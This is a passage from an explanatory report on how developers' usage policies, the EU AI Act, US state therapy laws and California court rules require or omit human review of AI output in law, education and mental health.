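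Like the citation checkers, a detector can still help a reviewer decide where to look first. But the reviewer should also check a random sample of the outputs the detector did not flag, since stubborn errors would be among them.

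## Rules on high-stakes use

Schools and courts cannot inspect a leading model's activations, but developers and legislators can restrict what people use it for. Their rules require people to check the model's output before relying on it, though they differ on which uses need a check and what counts as one.

### Developers' own limits

In 2022, BigScience, a large research collaboration, released the open language model BLOOM with a model card, a standard description of what a model is for and where it fails. An early version of the card, preserved in the record of Mitchell's edit *Adding blurb about mistaking sentience*, put high-stakes settings out of scope, including critical decisions and anything with material consequences for a person's livelihood or wellbeing. The card also warned that BLOOM's output could appear factual without being correct.

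A model card describes a model but is not legally binding. BigScience therefore wrote a licence for its model, BLOOM, with restrictions based partly on the uses that the card had ruled out, according to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) argues that legal and technical documents depend on each other in this way. For example, whether a use breaks privacy law may depend on how readily the model memorises documents, which someone has to measure. BigScience could not easily check whether people obeyed the licence, because anyone could download BLOOM and run it privately.

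Companies that run models on their own servers can monitor customers and suspend their accounts. New rules from two of these companies took effect in November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Qualified review and disclosure before advice reaches an individual, or before a recommended outcome decides a civil case | A licensed professional involved in any tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence; human review of automated high-stakes steps |
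| Education | Qualified review and disclosure for admissions, decisive exams and findings of misconduct | Human review of automated decisions that materially affect someone |
| Mental health | Qualified review and disclosure for assessing, diagnosing or treating a condition | A licensed professional involved if the advice requires a licence |

Disclosure here means telling the person affected that AI was involved. Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. This comes close to full human oversight, although the policy doesn't mention time for the review or access to sources. OpenAI asks for "appropriate involvement" by a professional, or for "human review", but doesn't define either term.

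Both policies allow teachers to generate analogies, since Anthropic exempts general educational content and an analogy is not a decision about anyone. A case like *Deleon*, in which Judge Newsom asked Claude what "physically restrained" means, is harder to classify. Anthropic now forbids using its products to make or suggest decisions about criminal sentences, but lets courts use them for legal research that doesn't serve a forbidden purpose. Newsom was researching a phrase, but its meaning bore directly on the length of a robber's sentence.

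It is also unclear how far these rules apply to people who ask on their own behalf. OpenAI's previous policy, from October 2025, prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional. ChatGPT kept answering legal and medical questions, as the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* told its clients to expect. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* described such disclaimers as a way of shifting liability to users. OpenAI's new wording applies to people who build or offer tools for others, so a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own lease no longer seems to violate the policy. Anthropic requires review before advice reaches "an individual who might rely on it". That could include a tenant who asks Claude the same question, although no one reviews Claude's answer before she sees it.

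These policies are terms between a company and its customers. If a customer sells unreviewed psychological reports, the company can close the account, but closing it does not help a client who has already read one.

### What the EU counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs outside assessment under EU safety law, as some medical devices do, or because it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads that list. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

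Annex III lists four uses in education:

- deciding who gets into an institution or course
- evaluating what people have learned
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can enter
- detecting forbidden behaviour during tests

The European Commission would apply the entry on evaluating learning only to evaluations that count towards a final result, such as a grade. Tutoring systems that give feedback along the way would not be high-risk, nor would most tools that students choose to use themselves.

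In the justice system, the Act covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. It also covers AI used in this way in arbitration and similar procedures whose outcome has legal effects. The Commission's draft distinguishes finding a text from interpreting it, so a program that retrieves past decisions by keyword is generally not covered, but one that assigns a meaning, resolves an ambiguity or draws a legal conclusion is likely to be.

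Summaries don't fit this distinction neatly. One of the draft's examples of likely high-risk assistance is identifying the legal issues in retrieved sources and "summarising the text". But the draft exempts a search engine that summarises published decisions, as a narrow procedural task. Either system could mislead a judge if its summary left out a condition that limits a ruling, much as chatbots' summaries of medical trials can mislead doctors.

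A company can't take its product out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because the category depends on the product's purpose. Exemptions cover systems that only do preparatory work or improve something a person has already finished, provided they don't profile individuals. One example is a tool that compares a judge's completed draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft has missed. This also has the advantage that the judge reaches a view before seeing any AI output.

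### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
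- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it safely

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list omits time, though "support" could include it. More importantly, Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are able to do. Apart from a special rule for biometric identification, it doesn't require anyone to check each output before it takes effect. A court could meet the design requirement with software that lets judges reject any suggested reading, even if no judge ever does.

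None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that companies lacked technical standards for how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026.

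The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A court that already uses an interpretation tool might therefore not need to comply for several more years.

### Three uses under the Act

| Use | Position under the high-risk rules |
|---|---|
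| A teacher's analogy generator | Not covered |
| A psychological report for a client or therapist | Not in Annex III; perhaps covered as a medical device |
| A psychological report that a court has ordered | Possibly covered |
| An interpretation tool built for judges | Very probably covered |
| A judge's question to a general chatbot | Doubtful |
| A lawyer's use of a chatbot to write a brief | Not covered as a justice system |

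The **analogy generator** is the easiest to classify. It helps to explain a topic and doesn't decide anyone's grade or course, so a false mapping in a physics lesson would break no high-risk rule. If the school added a feature that marked pupils' own analogies towards their final grade, the combined product would be high-risk. Without such a feature, only a general duty concerning staff knowledge of AI applies, and the 2026 amendment weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge.

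This gap is defensible where a teacher selects the analogies, since one bad analogy rarely changes the course of a pupil's education and the teacher can correct it later. It is harder to defend where a pupil studies alone. The draft excludes such tools because of their purpose, regardless of how often they are wrong.

Annex III doesn't list psychological reports like those GPT-4 wrote for clients in Seoul, and it has no entry for therapy. A tool intended to diagnose or treat a disorder may be a medical device under separate EU law, and would be high-risk if that law required outside assessment. A company that sold the same report as an aid to self-understanding might avoid that classification. The report's status can also depend on who ordered it. In the Commission's view, a court-appointed psychologist may sometimes act on the court's behalf, so software intended for that work could be high-risk.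 A psychologist hired by one of the parties doesn't act for the court, even if both experts use similar tools and the judge reads both reports.

A judge who asks a chatbot whether a trampoline counts as landscaping is asking it to resolve an ambiguity, which is the kind of task the draft describes. It is less clear whether the chatbot itself would count as high-risk, because its maker may not have intended it for judges. The Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service excluding those uses would not be enough if the marketing promoted them.

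By that test, Anthropic's policy may count against the company, because it allows customers to have Claude recommend the outcome of a civil case if a qualified person reviews the recommendation. That looks more like permission than exclusion, and human review doesn't change the classification. A court that formally adopted a general chatbot for interpreting law might also take on a developer's duties, because the Act imposes them on anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It is much less clear that one judge's question would have this effect.

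The justice category does not cover tools used by lawyers, since lawyers act for their clients and not for the court. The high-risk rules would therefore not apply to the software behind most filings with invented cases, which are the best-documented failure of AI in law. Courts can still punish the lawyers, as they did in *Mata* and many cases since.

### Laws on AI in therapy

Some American states regulate therapy directly. Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. It forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

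Professionals may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it for supplementary tasks such as keeping notes, but they remain fully responsible for the output. If they record or transcribe a session for this purpose, the client must first consent in writing. They may not let AI:

- make therapeutic decisions independently
- communicate therapeutically with clients
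- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

The third item on that list allows AI output after review, but the fourth has no such exception, so it is unclear whether an Illinois therapist could use reports like those in Kim's study. She could approve a suggested treatment plan, but using AI to identify a client's psychopathology and defence mechanisms arguably counts as detecting mental states, which would be unlawful even if she reviewed the report. The follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote for each client might also count as therapeutic communication if GPT-4 put them to the client directly. A general chatbot that tells users they are afraid of intimacy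 may fall outside the law if nobody has offered it as therapy.

Nevada passed a similar law in 2025. It bars companies from representing that an AI system can provide mental or behavioural health care, with civil penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for administrative support but must check what it produces. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental-health work of counsellors and psychologists. Utah's 2025 law allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human and restricts what their operators can do with users' data.

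### A policy for judges

California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, adopted a rule and an accompanying standard on generative AI in July 2025. Rule 10.430 requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on it. The policy must bar users from entering confidential information into public chatbots and require them to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct errors. It must also require disclosure when a work released to the public consists entirely of AI output.

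This mandatory policy covers everything court staff do, but it covers judges only outside their role of deciding cases. For deciding cases, Standard 10.80 gives judges similar guidance, worded as what they "should" do. The softer wording respects judges' independence, but it also makes the rules weakest where a wrong interpretation could do the most harm. Under the standard, a judge who asked a chatbot about "landscaping" while writing a ruling should consider disclosing AI use in material for the public, but she wouldn't have to publish her prompts, though Newsom published his.

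The standard also leaves the judge to decide how to verify a chatbot's account of an ordinary meaning. The checklist from Waldon and colleagues is stricter on this point, but courts need not follow it.

### People with nobody to ask

The main objection to requiring professional review of AI-generated advice is that many people's alternative to AI is a search engine or nothing, rather than a competent professional. A rule that a lawyer must review AI-generated legal advice makes little difference to someone who has a lawyer, but it may amount to a ban on advice for a tenant who can't afford one.

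In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a specially built chatbot. People with depression who used it improved substantially more than those waiting for access. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial provides some evidence for cheaper supervision and less for no supervision.

The evidence from law is mixed. Most of the American entries in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, who have the most to gain from a chatbot but are poorly equipped to notice an invented case. The database can't show how many others avoided a default judgment because a chatbot explained a form to them.

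Requiring review but making it quick, perhaps by having one therapist approve hundreds of reports a day, gives false assurance. A client who knows that no human has read her report has a reason to doubt it, and a therapist's signature removes that reason even if the therapist only skimmed the text. The signature also provides someone to blame. The officials who had ChatGPT classify research grants seem to have been nominal reviewers of this kind.

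This is a good argument against token review, but it doesn't show that people who have no professional to turn to are better off with no tailored help. An honest label also can't fully replace review, since the crowd workers in Jain's experiments over-relied on AI verdicts despite several warnings.

The current rules partly meet the objection by not requiring review of general information. Claude can explain to a tenant what a repair clause usually means without anyone reviewing the answer. But she probably wants to know whether her own landlord has broken the clause, and Anthropic's policy requires review for that.

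Where the law permits, Anthropic also waives prior review for a few decisions that are wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. This reduces delay, and refusals are still reviewed. Waiving review for favourable interpretations would be risky, because a flattering account of someone's character can be as false as a harsh one. In the experiment with fictitious predictions, people found the positive ones easier to believe.
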